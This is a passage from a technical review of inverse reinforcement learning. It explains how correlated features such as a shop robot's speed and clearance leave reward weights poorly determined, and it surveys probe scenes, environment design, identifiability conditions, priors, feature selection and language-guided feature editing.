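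The usual test of a fitted model is its likelihood or accuracy on held-out demonstrations. This works poorly when the held-out scenes have the same feature correlation as the training scenes, because a direction in weight space along which the likelihood was flat in training is also flat in the test.

In the shop, the learned weights would score worse than the true ones by an average of 0.018 per held-out demonstration. Over 50 demonstrations, the expected gap is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 1.3, so the learned weights would score better in about a quarter of tests. It would take around 440 held-out demonstrations for the expected gap to reach two standard deviations. The robots that failed after reaching more than 90% accuracy on test comparisons had passed a test of this kind.

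A probe scene gives the person a choice in which the features move in opposite directions, for example between the fast run close to people and the slow run far from them. As on the crowded Saturday, the learned weights predict the fast run 88% of the time and the true weights 40%. Each answer lowers the log-likelihood of the learned weights relative to the true ones by 0.65 on average, 36 times as much as an ordinary demonstration. It would take about five probes to favour the true weights by 20 to 1, or about 170 ordinary demonstrations.

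If the person took the fast run in four of ten probes, the engineer could reject the fitted weights, because under them four or fewer would occur in only about one in 2,500 sets of ten probes. In the experiment with coloured cubes, swapping the colours similarly revealed errors that the original test pairs had not.

Villin and colleagues define a score, "information gain", that can help to choose probes. It is the largest ratio, over all directions, between the information a new environment would provide and the information already collected. Another scene like the recorded ones scores 0.02, or 1/50, while the probe scores 0.34 at the learned weights. They also prove that, once the estimate is reasonably good, the reward lost in an environment is at most this score times a factor that is the same for all environments, so the learned weights could do the most harm in scenes with high scores.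 To compute the score, the engineer has to think of each candidate scene and have a model of it.

A probe must also be a choice the person takes seriously. People may choose differently when answering an on-screen question about an imaginary crowd than when steering a real robot past customers.

### What these checks miss

All the calculations on the recorded demonstrations assume that the features and the choice model are right. If either is wrong, the checks may even improve. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (Kalnins and Praitis Hill, 2023) shows that omitting a relevant variable lowers the inflation factors of the others while biasing their coefficients. If the engineer deletes clearance, every check on the remaining weight, speed, looks better than before. Its inflation factor falls from 10.3 to 1, and the interval for the weight narrows to between 0.53 and 1.08.

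Noise has a similar effect. The noisy clearance sensor from the earlier example lowers the correlation between speed and measured clearance from 0.95 to 0.85, and the inflation factor from 10.3 to 3.6. With 500 demonstrations, the interval for the speed weight would be roughly 0.68 ± 0.17, even though the person in that example did not care about speed.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints as well as preferences if the model leaves out the states behind them. For example, a traveller who doesn't know about a faster route may appear to dislike it.

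Probe scenes can catch some of these errors because they compare predictions with new choices. With the noisy sensor, the learned weights predict that the person will take the fast run close to people 69% of the time, but the person would do so only 12% of the time. The mismatch does not identify the cause. A missing feature can also make the probe misleading. If the quiet detour runs through the stockroom, someone who avoids it because of its rough floor will appear to prefer speed to clearance.

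When the demonstrator is an exact optimiser, the recovery matrix of Jin and colleagues provides a test for missing features. If the list contains all the relevant features, the matrix cannot have full column rank, so full column rank suggests that a relevant feature is missing. This test is less useful for real demonstrations because sensor noise also raises the rank and people are seldom exact optimisers.

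The choice model needs its own check. If people choose as the maximum-entropy model assumes, the squared components of the individual demonstrations' gradients along an eigenvector should add up to roughly its eigenvalue. If the sum along the difference were 5 instead of 2.5, the standard errors in that direction would be about 30% too small. The engineer can correct them with the covariance formula that does not assume the model is right.

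### What to report

A published fit should include more than the two numbers 0.9 and −0.1. For the shop, the main results would look like this.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed weight + clearance weight | 0.8 | 0.52 to 1.08 |
| Speed weight − clearance weight | 1.0 | −0.75 to 2.75 |
| Speed weight | 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.79 |
| Clearance weight | −0.1 | −0.99 to 0.79 |
| Probability of choosing fast and roomy over slow and cramped | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
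| Probability of choosing fast and close to people over slow and far from them | 0.88 | 0.18 to 0.996 |

Separate intervals for the weights do not show which combinations of weights fit the data. Weights of 1.7 and 0.7 both lie inside their intervals, but together they lower the log-likelihood by more than 60, because the errors in the two weights have a correlation of −0.95. In the shop, adding 0.6 to one weight and subtracting 0.6 from the other lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.9, whereas adding 0.6 to both lowers it by 35. Reporting the full covariance matrix, or at least the direction in which the likelihood is nearly flat, makes this dependence visible.

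The speed weight is barely significant at the usual level and the clearance weight is not, so a reader could conclude that this person cares only about speed. The report should omit the exchange rate between the two features, because the interval for the clearance weight includes zero and so allows almost any ratio.

The last two rows are useful to readers who care more about behaviour than weights. Wieland and colleagues compute such intervals directly by fixing a prediction and finding the best fit that produces it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives intervals for the learned reward from the information matrix.

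With many features, the engineer can list the few eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and describe each in words, such as "speed against clearance". The report should also give the units of the features, the number of independent scenes, the penalty, the starting weights and how the engineer generated the alternatives. Without these, another engineer could not tell whether a different split of weight among correlated features came from a different person or only from different settings.

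## Demonstrations that separate correlated features

Demonstrations in the probe scenes that expose wrong weights can also help correct those weights. A demonstration adds information only along feature directions in which the alternatives in its scene differ, so a few demonstrations in a new kind of scene can teach the robot more than hundreds in the usual aisles.

### Ten more demonstrations

Suppose the engineer already has 50 demonstrations from the shop's usual aisles and can afford ten more. A scene with unit variances and correlation ρ adds 1 − ρ to the curvature along the difference between the speed and clearance weights, and 1 + ρ to the curvature along their sum. The variance of the estimated difference is 2 divided by the total curvature along it. The standard errors of the difference are therefore

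50 from the usual aisles: √(2 / (50 × 0.05)) = √(2 / 2.5) = 0.89

ten more from the same aisles: √(2 / (2.5 + 10 × 0.05)) = √(2 / 3.0) = 0.82

ten from scenes with correlation −0.95: √(2 / (2.5 + 10 × 1.95)) = √(2 / 22) = 0.30

One demonstration with correlation −0.95 gives as much information about the difference between the weights as 39 ordinary ones, so the engineer would need 390 more runs through the usual aisles to match the ten new demonstrations. Even one such demonstration lowers the standard error of the difference to 0.67. The new demonstrations add almost no information about the sum of the weights, but the old ones had already determined it well.

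Other kinds of scene fall in between.

| Ten added demonstrations | Standard error of the difference | Standard error of the speed weight | Speed weight negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.45 | 25% |
| Same aisles | 0.82 | 0.41 | 23% |
| Only speed varies | 0.53 | 0.26 | 12% |
| Speed and clearance uncorrelated | 0.40 | 0.21 | 8% |
| Correlation −0.95 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 4% |

Even in the last row, the robot would make the wrong choice on the crowded Saturday in about 25% of samples, down from 41%, because the true difference is only −0.2.

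Separated scenes also reduce an error that more data from the usual aisles would leave untouched. For the person who cared only about clearance, a sensor with a noise variance of 0.25 led to fitted weights of 0.28 on clearance and 0.68 on speed. If ten scenes in 60 have a correlation of −0.95, the average covariance within scenes falls from 0.95 to 0.633, and the equations for the clearance weight a and the speed weight b become

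1.25 a + 0.633 b = 1

0.633 a + b = 0.633

The solution is 0.71 for clearance and 0.19 for speed, which is much closer to the true 1 and 0.

These figures assume that the person applies the same weights in both kinds of scene. Someone who becomes more cautious in a crowd has no single clearance weight, so adding more scenes cannot recover one.

### Choosing the scenes

To plan scenes that separate correlated features, the engineer finds the flat direction from the information matrix and looks for choices whose options differ along it. If the demonstrator optimises exactly, the recovery matrix can also reveal the flat direction. In the shop, this direction trades speed against clearance.

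A choice between two options whose features differ by Δf adds p(1−p)(v·Δf)² to the curvature along a unit vector v, where p is the probability of choosing one of them. For a fast run close to people and a slow run far from them, (v·Δf)² is 8. The choice adds 1.9 under the true weights, where p = 0.40, but only 0.8 under the fitted weights of 0.9 and −0.1, where p = 0.88. The engineer has to plan with the fitted weights, so it makes sense to refit them and recompute the curvature after every few demonstrations.

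Options that are further apart are usually better. Doubling Δf multiplies (v·Δf)² by four, while p(1−p) shrinks slowly until the person almost always chooses the same side. The best gap in reward is about 2.4 points, at which the person takes the preferred option 92% of the time. In the shop, that would require options 12 standard deviations apart in both features, so the engineer should make them as different as the building and safety allow. Other features should stay equal across the options, or vary in both directions over several scenes, to avoid creating a new correlation.

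Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that moving objects or adding obstacles takes little effort. They let the learner choose the environment for the person's next demonstration. The learner samples plausible rewards from its posterior. For each candidate environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average loss over these rewards. The loss for each reward is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that reward. The learner requests a demonstration in the environment where this minimum average loss is largest.

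In the shop example, the fitted weights and their standard errors represent the learner's belief. When the choice is between a fast, roomy run and a slow, cramped one, the best policy has an expected loss of almost zero. When the choice is between the fast run close to people and the slow run far from them, the expected loss is 0.12, so the learner queries that choice.

This criterion avoids using demonstrations to learn weights that never affect a choice, which a criterion based on uncertainty alone could do. It also avoids environments where every policy does equally badly, because the choice of policy makes no difference there. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the score is zero in every candidate environment, optimizing the average reward under the posterior leads to optimal behaviour in all of them. The proof does not cover environments outside the candidate list.

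In the maze example, there are three goal squares, and the expert always walks to the nearest one while avoiding lava. Repeating one maze would show only one goal, so the learner changed the maze over three rounds and found all three goals and most of the lava. The paper also reports that the method is more robust to changed dynamics than other methods on larger mazes and simulated robots. The Bayesian version of the algorithm is so slow that the paper recommends it only for small problems and uses an approximate version elsewhere.

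### Identification from several environments

How different the environments must be is partly a question of rank. In one environment, a person's policy π determines the reward only up to an arbitrary number v(s) for each state s:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here T gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a, γ discounts later rewards, and λ measures how much the expert varies their actions. A second expert with the same reward in another environment gives a second expression, with its own numbers v(s). Setting the two expressions equal produces linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states.

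A constant added to every reward always remains undetermined. Rolland and colleagues prove that two experts determine the reward up to this constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. If the reward is also a weighted sum of d features, the d weights are also unknowns, and further equations set the weighted sum equal to the first expert's expression for the reward. When no weighted sum of the features is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d for the enlarged matrix is enough to determine the weights exactly.

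In one experiment, Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts at random. Productivity here is exogenous, meaning that its course doesn't depend on the agent's actions or the other variables. They prove that when an exogenous variable is present, no number of experts can determine an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. The model had 400 states, and with two experts the rank was 552 instead of the necessary 799. When they restricted the reward to three features (output, capital left after depreciation, and investment), the rank rose to 803, or 2 × 400 + 3, which was enough to recover the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. Customers who wander around a shop regardless of the robot are also exogenous, so naming the features there can help determine the reward when adding experts can't.

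A robot can also behave well in a new environment even when the experts' behaviour does not determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid world in which a random wind pushes the agent. Four experts, each acting under a different wind distribution, did not determine the reward, but any reward that fitted all four led to optimal behaviour under other wind distributions. A fifth expert added no information. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number four is related to the number of wind directions.

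In an ordinary grid world, two experts in the same environment with different discount factors were enough to determine the reward up to a constant. This works only if the learner knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the learner assumes the wrong ones, the set of rewards that reproduce the experts' policies may exclude the true reward. With enough experts, a reward that reproduces all their policies exists for only a small set of discount factors, which helps the learner infer them.

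With named features, demonstrations in one environment can be enough to determine the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies experts who also obey safety constraints. A single expert's behavior determines a linear reward if no non-zero weighted sum of the features equals a shaping term, a combination of the constraint costs, or a sum of the two. This condition would fail if the shop demonstrator had to keep total closeness to people under a limit and the reward contained the same closeness feature. Avoiding people because of the limit could then look like a preference.

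All these rank conditions assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the reward can remain almost undetermined even when the rank condition holds. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states, one of which has a reward of 1. In one environment, the expert's actions do not affect the next state. In the other, a single action in a single state has a small effect β on the next state. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But when β is small, the reversed reward, which penalises the good state, explains both experts almost perfectly and leads to bad behaviour in a third environment where actions have larger effects.

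The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the engineer rearranged the shelves so that the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.94, ten demonstrations in the new layout would reduce the standard error of the difference only to 0.80. The paper uses the angles between environments, rather than a yes-or-no test, to guarantee that a learned reward transfers to any dynamics if at least two experts act in sufficiently different environments and the reward explains their behavior well enough.

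### Learning from surprises

The engineer could also let the robot start work and learn from its mistakes. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh study a robot that performs a series of tasks for one person. The reward in each task is the person's unknown reward plus a task reward that the robot knows.

If the robot can choose the tasks, it can find the unknown reward by binary search. From every state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. The robot sets the known reward of each state, and the person stays if the sum of the known and unknown rewards is above zero and moves if it is below. Each demonstration halves the range of possible unknown rewards for every state at once. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01.

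Usually the tasks come from elsewhere. In that case, the robot acts and the person checks the result. If the robot's loss exceeds a tolerance ε, this counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour. Amin and colleagues keep an ellipsoid that contains every reward still consistent with the demonstrations, and the robot acts on the reward at its centre. After a surprise, they cut the ellipsoid through its centre, discard the half that the demonstration contradicts, and enclose the rest in a new, smaller ellipsoid. Rewards very close to the true one always survive, so the shrinking must stop. For d features, the number of surprises is at most

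2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

With a tolerance ε of 0.1 and suitably scaled features, this bound is 48 for two features and about 1,065 for ten. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bound smaller than a constant multiple of d log(1/ε), where d is the number of features.

This result limits the number of surprises but does not guarantee that the robot will learn the true weights. On ordinary days, a robot with weights of 0.9 on speed and −0.1 on clearance would surprise nobody, so it would learn nothing. The person's demonstration would start to correct the weights only after the robot lost 0.4 of true reward on the crowded Saturday. Until then, the person would have to check every run, and the robot would make its mistake among real customers.

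Amin and colleagues also consider a robot that must stay in one environment but can choose the task rewards. The robot can never learn the reward along an exactly flat direction. If no direction is exactly flat, the upper bound on its error is inversely proportional to a diversity score, which is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the options' features after subtracting their average. The three aisles of the shop have a score of 0.03. Adding the fast run close to people and the slow run far from them raises the score to 2.0, which reduces the bound to about one fiftieth.

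### Showing one feature at a time

In the methods described so far, the person demonstrates the whole task. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced feature traces, which teach a feature separately from the reward. In a feature trace, the person moves the robot from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low, so that the feature decreases throughout. To teach a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels comfortable.

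Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, train a small neural network φ on these traces. The network learns to give the earlier of any two states in a trace a higher value, using the formula for pairwise comparisons with φ in place of the reward. A trace of 31 states, about the average length in their experiments, contains 465 such pairs. The training also encourages φ to start at the same high value and end at the same low one in every trace. Once the network has learned each feature, the robot learns the weights from demonstrations or pushes, as before.

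Feature traces do not determine the weights. If the learned features still vary together in the demonstrations, their weights are as uncertain as they would be for hand-written features. A trace does show robot states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as holding the cup directly above the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint arm with six features, including height above the table and distance from a person. Ten traces gave features close to the true ones in most cases, and four were enough for the table and laptop features. In a user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were far more accurate than untrained networks and did not differ significantly in accuracy from expert-taught features (p = 0.096). Participants felt they had taught the robot well, but the evidence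 that they found the process easy was weaker, and some complained about steering the arm with a mouse.

The researchers then compared the rewards with those of a neural network that learned from demonstrations alone.

| Setting | Features taught by experts | Features taught by study participants |
|---|---|---|
| One feature missing, the others known | More accurate rewards than demonstrations alone | More accurate rewards than demonstrations alone |
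| All features learned from scratch | More accurate rewards overall; better behaviour with two or three features | No reliable advantage |

The comparison in the right-hand column gave the baseline an advantage, because its demonstrations came from experts with the real arm. But the baseline also had to discover the features from raw positions, so the results do not show whether traces are better than well-chosen demonstrations when the engineer already knows the features, as in the shop.

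Correlations also interfered with feature learning. The full description of the arm had 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the network often relied on accidental relations among them. Bobu and colleagues reduced the description to 36 numbers, but training on positions and orientations together still gave poor features, so they trained on one or the other. An automatic rule for choosing between them was right about 85% of the time. If a person in the shop always slowed down near customers while tracing clearance, the network could learn to confuse clearance with speed, so the traces should include different speeds.

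Bobu and colleagues note that some features are hard to trace, including slowing down near objects, abstract ideas such as comfort, and constraints that switch on abruptly. In their method, when the robot's existing features cannot explain a push, the robot asks for the missing feature and then updates only that feature's weight, following the one-at-a-time rule for corrections.

### Features that nobody can or should separate

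No scene can separate features that are tied by definition, such as log headway, which equals log gap minus log speed. The engineer can remove log headway, adding its weight to the weight on log gap and subtracting it from the weight on log speed.

A physical relation between features may hold only in one place. On a given bend, speed determines sideways acceleration, but a driver choosing between two routes may face bends of different radii. Driving at 20 metres per second round a bend of radius 200 metres and at 10 metres per second round one of radius 50 metres both give a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, so a choice between these routes varies speed while sideways acceleration stays the same. A software cap that ties the shop robot's speed to its clearance can make the weights on speed and clearance impossible to separate. This does no harm while the cap remains,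 but the engineer should record the dependence in case someone later removes the cap.

Other combinations are possible but too dangerous to try among real customers. A demonstrator with the true weights would choose the fast run close to people in about four of ten probe scenes. The engineer could instead ask the person to drive through an empty, wide aisle at whatever speed they like. Clearance then stays the same while speed varies, and ten such runs lower the standard error of the difference to 0.53.

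Comparisons of simulated runs can get closer to 0.30. If the person answers as they would act, each comparison between the fast run close to people and the slow run far from them adds 1.9 to the curvature, almost as much as a real demonstration in a scene with correlation −0.95. Cardboard boxes could stand in for customers in a real aisle, but the person may worry less about hitting a box, which would make the clearance weight too low. The person could also tell the robot to put clearance before speed near customers, if the robot can connect those words to its features.

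## Extra assumptions, and planning with the ambiguity left in

If the person tells the robot to put clearance before speed, the engineer can add that to the fit as a constraint on the weights. Like the other assumptions in this table, it comes from outside the demonstrations. The table gives the best-fitting weights for the shop under each assumption.

| Added assumption | Speed weight | Clearance weight | Fall in log-likelihood | Choice on the crowded Saturday |
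|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | Fast, close to people |
| No negative weights | 0.81 | 0 | 0.02 | Fast, close to people |
| Clearance weight at least as large as speed weight | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 | Tie |
| Only clearance matters | 0 | 0.76 | 1.97 | Slow, far from people |

Adding any one of these assumptions makes the 50 demonstrations at most about seven times less probable. The engineer therefore can't tell from the demonstrations which assumption is right, although what the robot does on Saturday depends on that choice.

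### Sign limits and priors

A sign limit is safest where nobody would dispute the sign. For example, no driver wants a higher chance of a crash. In the shop, ruling out negative weights removes the possibility that the person likes squeezing past customers. But it doesn't change which of the two weights is larger, so the robot still makes the wrong choice on Saturday in about 41% of samples.

Requiring both weights to be at least zero helps more if the engineer keeps the whole range of plausible weights instead of the single best fit. With a flat prior, this limit raises the probability that clearance outweighs speed from 13% to 28%, and the average weights become about 0.51 for speed and 0.29 for clearance.

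More data cannot correct the error caused by a wrong sign limit. Suppose an engineer assumes that everyone likes fast deliveries, but the demonstrator slightly dislikes speed, with true weights of −0.2 for speed and 1.0 for clearance. With 5,000 demonstrations, the fit would set the speed weight to exactly zero and the clearance weight to 0.81. The standard error of the clearance weight would be only 0.014, so the engineer would be confident in a number that is 0.19 too low.

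A prior can express a softer belief. Suppose the engineer has already learned the weights of other staff from well-separated scenes, and found that their speed weight minus their clearance weight averages −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Combining this prior with the 50 demonstrations, which put the difference at 1.0, gives an estimate of 0.09, with the prior supplying 76% of the precision. The new estimate is closer to the truth for a typical demonstrator, whose true difference is −0.2. But for an unusual colleague whose true difference is 1.0, the average estimate would also be 0.09, and the engineer would conclude that this person is much like everyone else. Giving the data as much influence as this prior would take 160 ordinary demonstrations, or about four in scenes where the features have a correlation of −0.95.

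### Rewards with few features

Another common assumption is that people care about only a few things. If the person in the shop cared only about clearance, with a weight of 0.8, an engineer who kept whichever single feature fitted better would choose clearance in about 81% of samples of 50 demonstrations and about 96% of samples of 200. For the usual demonstrator, who cares about both clearance and speed, the same rule keeps clearance in 59% of samples and speed in 41%, and it is always wrong because it gives the other feature a weight of zero. An L1 penalty has a similar effect on correlated features.

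Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), apply the idea to rewards that change over time. Knowing the policy determines such a reward only up to an arbitrary number for each state at each time step. They choose among the remaining candidates either by picking the reward that changes least often, which they can find exactly by working backwards from the end of the task, or by picking the reward that needs the fewest features. For the second method, they write the rewards at each time step as the columns of a matrix, whose rank is the number of features needed. Minimising the rank is too hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead.

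They tested both in a simulated 5×5 grid. For the switching version, the true reward changed five times during a 50-step task. Given the exact policy, or 8 million trajectories, the method found all five changes. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. When data are scarce, the method tends to return a simpler reward than the true one.

In the other experiment, an agent's interest in its home and a source of water varied over time. Shehab and colleagues then moved the learned reward to a grid with blocked passages and measured the log-likelihood of the agent's behaviour there. The reward with few features scored −1.252, close to the true reward's −1.250. An ordinary maximum-entropy fit, which was given the true features but assumed constant weights, scored −1.324. The true reward had two features, so the assumption of few features was correct in this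 test.

The method identifies the reward but not the features that make it up. Any two independent mixtures of "home" and "water" span the same rewards, so Shehab and colleagues had to align their recovered features with the true ones before they could compare the weights. Someone who wants to know how much a person values speed would still have to work out which features make up the reward.

### Scoring features one at a time

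Engineers often filter a long list of candidate features before learning the reward weights. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products. They estimate each demonstrated trajectory's probability from how densely the demonstrations cover the states it visits. In the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory's log-probability equals its reward plus a constant, so a feature that predicts the log-probability should also matter for the reward. They score each candidate with an F-statistic, which measures how well that feature alone predicts the log-probability, and keep those with the highest scores. They then learn the weights of these features with a maximum-entropy fit.

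This filter cannot resolve a correlated pair. If the person in the shop cares only about clearance, clearance has a correlation of 1 with the reward, and speed has a correlation of 0.95 although its weight is zero. Both would score far above an unrelated feature. If the filter keeps both, the flat direction remains when the weights are fitted. If it keeps only one, the choice depends on a small difference between two high scores.

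The filter can also discard an important feature. Suppose the person gives clearance a weight of 1 and speed a weight of −0.95. Faster runs have more clearance, so the two effects cancel and speed has no correlation with the reward. Dropping speed would reduce the fitted clearance weight from 1 to about 0.10.

In a follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the scoring ignores interactions between features, and they leave these to the later fit. In the shop, however, the fit lacks the necessary information.

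The filter is still useful for removing unnecessary features. In a cart-pole balancing task, policies trained on a reward with all the candidate features scored 114.7 out of a possible 500, while policies trained on a reward with only the selected features scored 454.9. On two other tasks, selection made almost no difference to the score. The follow-up used 10 to 20 reward parameters on four tasks with simulated walking and running robots, and its policies scored higher on all four than those from neural networks with 609 reward parameters.

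The follow-up also tested what a single weight means, which few studies do. When the researchers changed the weight on one state variable of a simulated running robot and left the other weights alone, its forward speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17 or fell to 0.09, depending on the change. The standard deviations, between 0.08 and 0.18, are larger than these differences, so the evidence is weak, but changing one weight while holding the others fixed is the right test.

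### Language that marks what matters

A person can often say what they care about more easily than they can demonstrate it. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a language model to turn such a statement into a restriction on the reward. Their robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe its state. The method has four steps:

1. The person demonstrates the task and gives an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop".
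2. A language model (GPT-4o) reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. The result is the mask.
3. During training, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the learned reward.
4. The program fits the reward to the demonstrations with this penalty added to the usual maximum-entropy objective.

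The reward in the paper is a neural network that also takes the instruction as input. If the reward is linear instead, adding noise ε to feature j changes it by wⱼε. The noise averages ½, so the average penalty is |wⱼ|/2 for each state. The mask therefore acts as an L1 penalty on only the weights of the features marked irrelevant.

When features are correlated, a small amount of this penalty is enough to remove a weight. In the shop, suppose the person says "Keep away from the customers" and the language model marks speed as irrelevant. A penalty of 4.4 per unit of speed weight reduces the fitted speed weight from 0.9 to exactly zero, and the clearance weight rises from −0.1 to 0.76. With uncorrelated features, removing the same speed weight would take a penalty of 45. The robot now makes the right choice on Saturday, but it ignores speed even in roomy aisles, where speed matters to the person.

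The same weakness lets a wrong mask take effect easily. If the language model marked clearance as irrelevant instead, a penalty of 0.5 would be enough to remove it. If the person said "Be quick, but mind the customers", the language model should mark both features as relevant. The mask would then add nothing, because it can remove a feature but can't determine the relative importance of the two that remain.

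In simulation, Hwang and colleagues gave each simulated person a weight of −1, 0 or 1 on five features and measured how often the learned reward ranked two new trajectories correctly. The masked method did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. A reward network that received the instruction only as an input needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

They also tried deleting the irrelevant numbers instead of penalising changes. With perfect masks, this also beat the network without masks. With masks from the language model it performed poorly, especially as demonstrations accumulated, because the network could not recover a number deleted by mistake. The penalty worked much better with these masks because the demonstrations could partly override it. This was possible because the simulated scenes varied the positions of the objects, the start and the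 goal. Demonstrations in which two features always move together cannot override the penalty in this way.

Vague instructions made the masks worse. Hwang and colleagues shortened instructions to phrases such as "Stay away" or "Table". A second language model, GPT-5, then compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposed what the person might have meant. The table gives precision, the share of the numbers the language model marked relevant that were relevant, and recall, the share of the relevant numbers that it marked.

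| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Clarification mostly removes false alarms, which would have let irrelevant features back into the reward. It slightly increases the more harmful error of missing something the person cares about. On average, 76% of the clarifications included the right instruction. The test covered only six preferences, each about a single object. With several objects, a demonstration that avoids two of them would be harder to interpret.

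On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the trajectories chosen using the masked reward lost 45% less true reward than those chosen using the network without masks. With perfect masks, they lost 59% less. Newer language models may close some of the gap between these two results, but they can't recover a preference that the person neither stated nor showed.

### Editing the list of features

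A mask works only if the list already contains the right features. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extend the list. Its method, ALGAE, gives the model a demonstration and the robot's current best attempt, and the model proposes one feature that explains the difference. The model then writes code to compute the feature, a maximum-entropy fit sets the weights, and the cycle repeats until the robot's behaviour matches the demonstration.

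Adding features one at a time worked better than asking for all plausible features at once. In a task where a robot arm had to avoid passing a cup over a laptop, ALGAE, which adds features one at a time, scored 0.90 after the goal moved, on a scale from 0 (worst trajectory) to 1 (best). Asking for all the features at once scored 0.53, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the irrelevant features this included.

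*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a successor called FLEX, which learns a linear reward and takes corrections in ordinary language. After a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can edit the features in three ways, in a fixed order. It can add a missing feature (distance to the laptop), generalise one that is too narrow (distance to any electronic device), and mask those that no longer seem relevant (distance to a bowl). The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

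The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that starts from an exhaustive list and only masks items in it, and with a single request to the language model to rewrite the list. The scores, on the same scale from 0 to 1, come from small navigation tasks that call for different edits.

| Method | Add | Generalise | Mask | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
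| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Mask an exhaustive list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

In a study, 12 participants each typed a series of five corrections for each of three methods. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE on task performance (p = 0.035), on understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and on avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). Against the masking method, only the difference in understanding was significant. Participants worked from assigned preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the study did not test unusual ones.

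Both methods depend on the language model's common sense. Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE works only when the model's expectations agree with what the person wants, and FLEX fails on personal or counterintuitive preferences. A shop assistant who wants the robot to stay near customers so that customers can take things from it might instead get a feature for keeping away from them.

FLEX also ignores what a correction implies about the size of a weight. It uses "Stay even further away from the laptop" only to identify the laptop as relevant, which it had already done. In the shop, the list of features was right from the beginning, and the missing information was how two of the weights compared. If the engineer turned "clearance matters more than speed" into a constraint and averaged over all the weights still consistent with the demonstrations, the result would be about 0.18 for speed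 and 0.62 for clearance, close to the true 0.3 and 0.5.

### Agreement across demonstrators

Recordings of several people make a different kind of assumption possible. If all of them are good at the same task, the reward for that task should explain each person's behavior separately, and anything that explains only some people's behavior probably reflects personal habits. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) builds this idea into the maximum-entropy fit.

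An ordinary fit pools the recordings and matches the average features of the pool. For each demonstrator e, Ovinnikov and colleagues add the penalty

‖ demonstrated features of e − features expected under the model ‖²

The features come from a neural network, and the penalty steers the network towards features that match for every demonstrator at once.

The missing floor feature shows why pooling hides problems. In the shop where smooth aisles tend to be faster, leaving out the person's liking for smooth floors gave a speed weight of 0.2 instead of the true −0.2. In a second shop, where smoothness and speed are unrelated, the fitted weight is −0.2. Pooling equal numbers of recordings from the two shops gives a weight of 0, which leaves a gap of 0.2 in average speed in each shop, in opposite directions. These gaps cancel in the pooled fit, but not in the penalty, which adds their squares.

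In a small grid world, three groups of experts took different routes to the same goal, and one group supplied most of the recordings. The ordinary fit, with or without an L2 penalty, partly failed to recover a useful reward, while the reward learned with the other penalty took all the routes into account. The comparison relied on pictures of the reward rather than a measured score.

Ovinnikov and colleagues also learned rewards for five simulated walking and running robots, then used them to train new policies after changing the robots' mass, joints, motors or ground friction. The penalty improved the true reward earned for all three learning algorithms they tried. When they varied the size of the change in body mass, the penalty helped on three of the five robots and did no harm on the other two. They report the three best penalty strengths for each robot, but an engineer without access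 to the true reward could not identify these. They also made their demonstrators differ by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions, while people's habits may differ more systematically.

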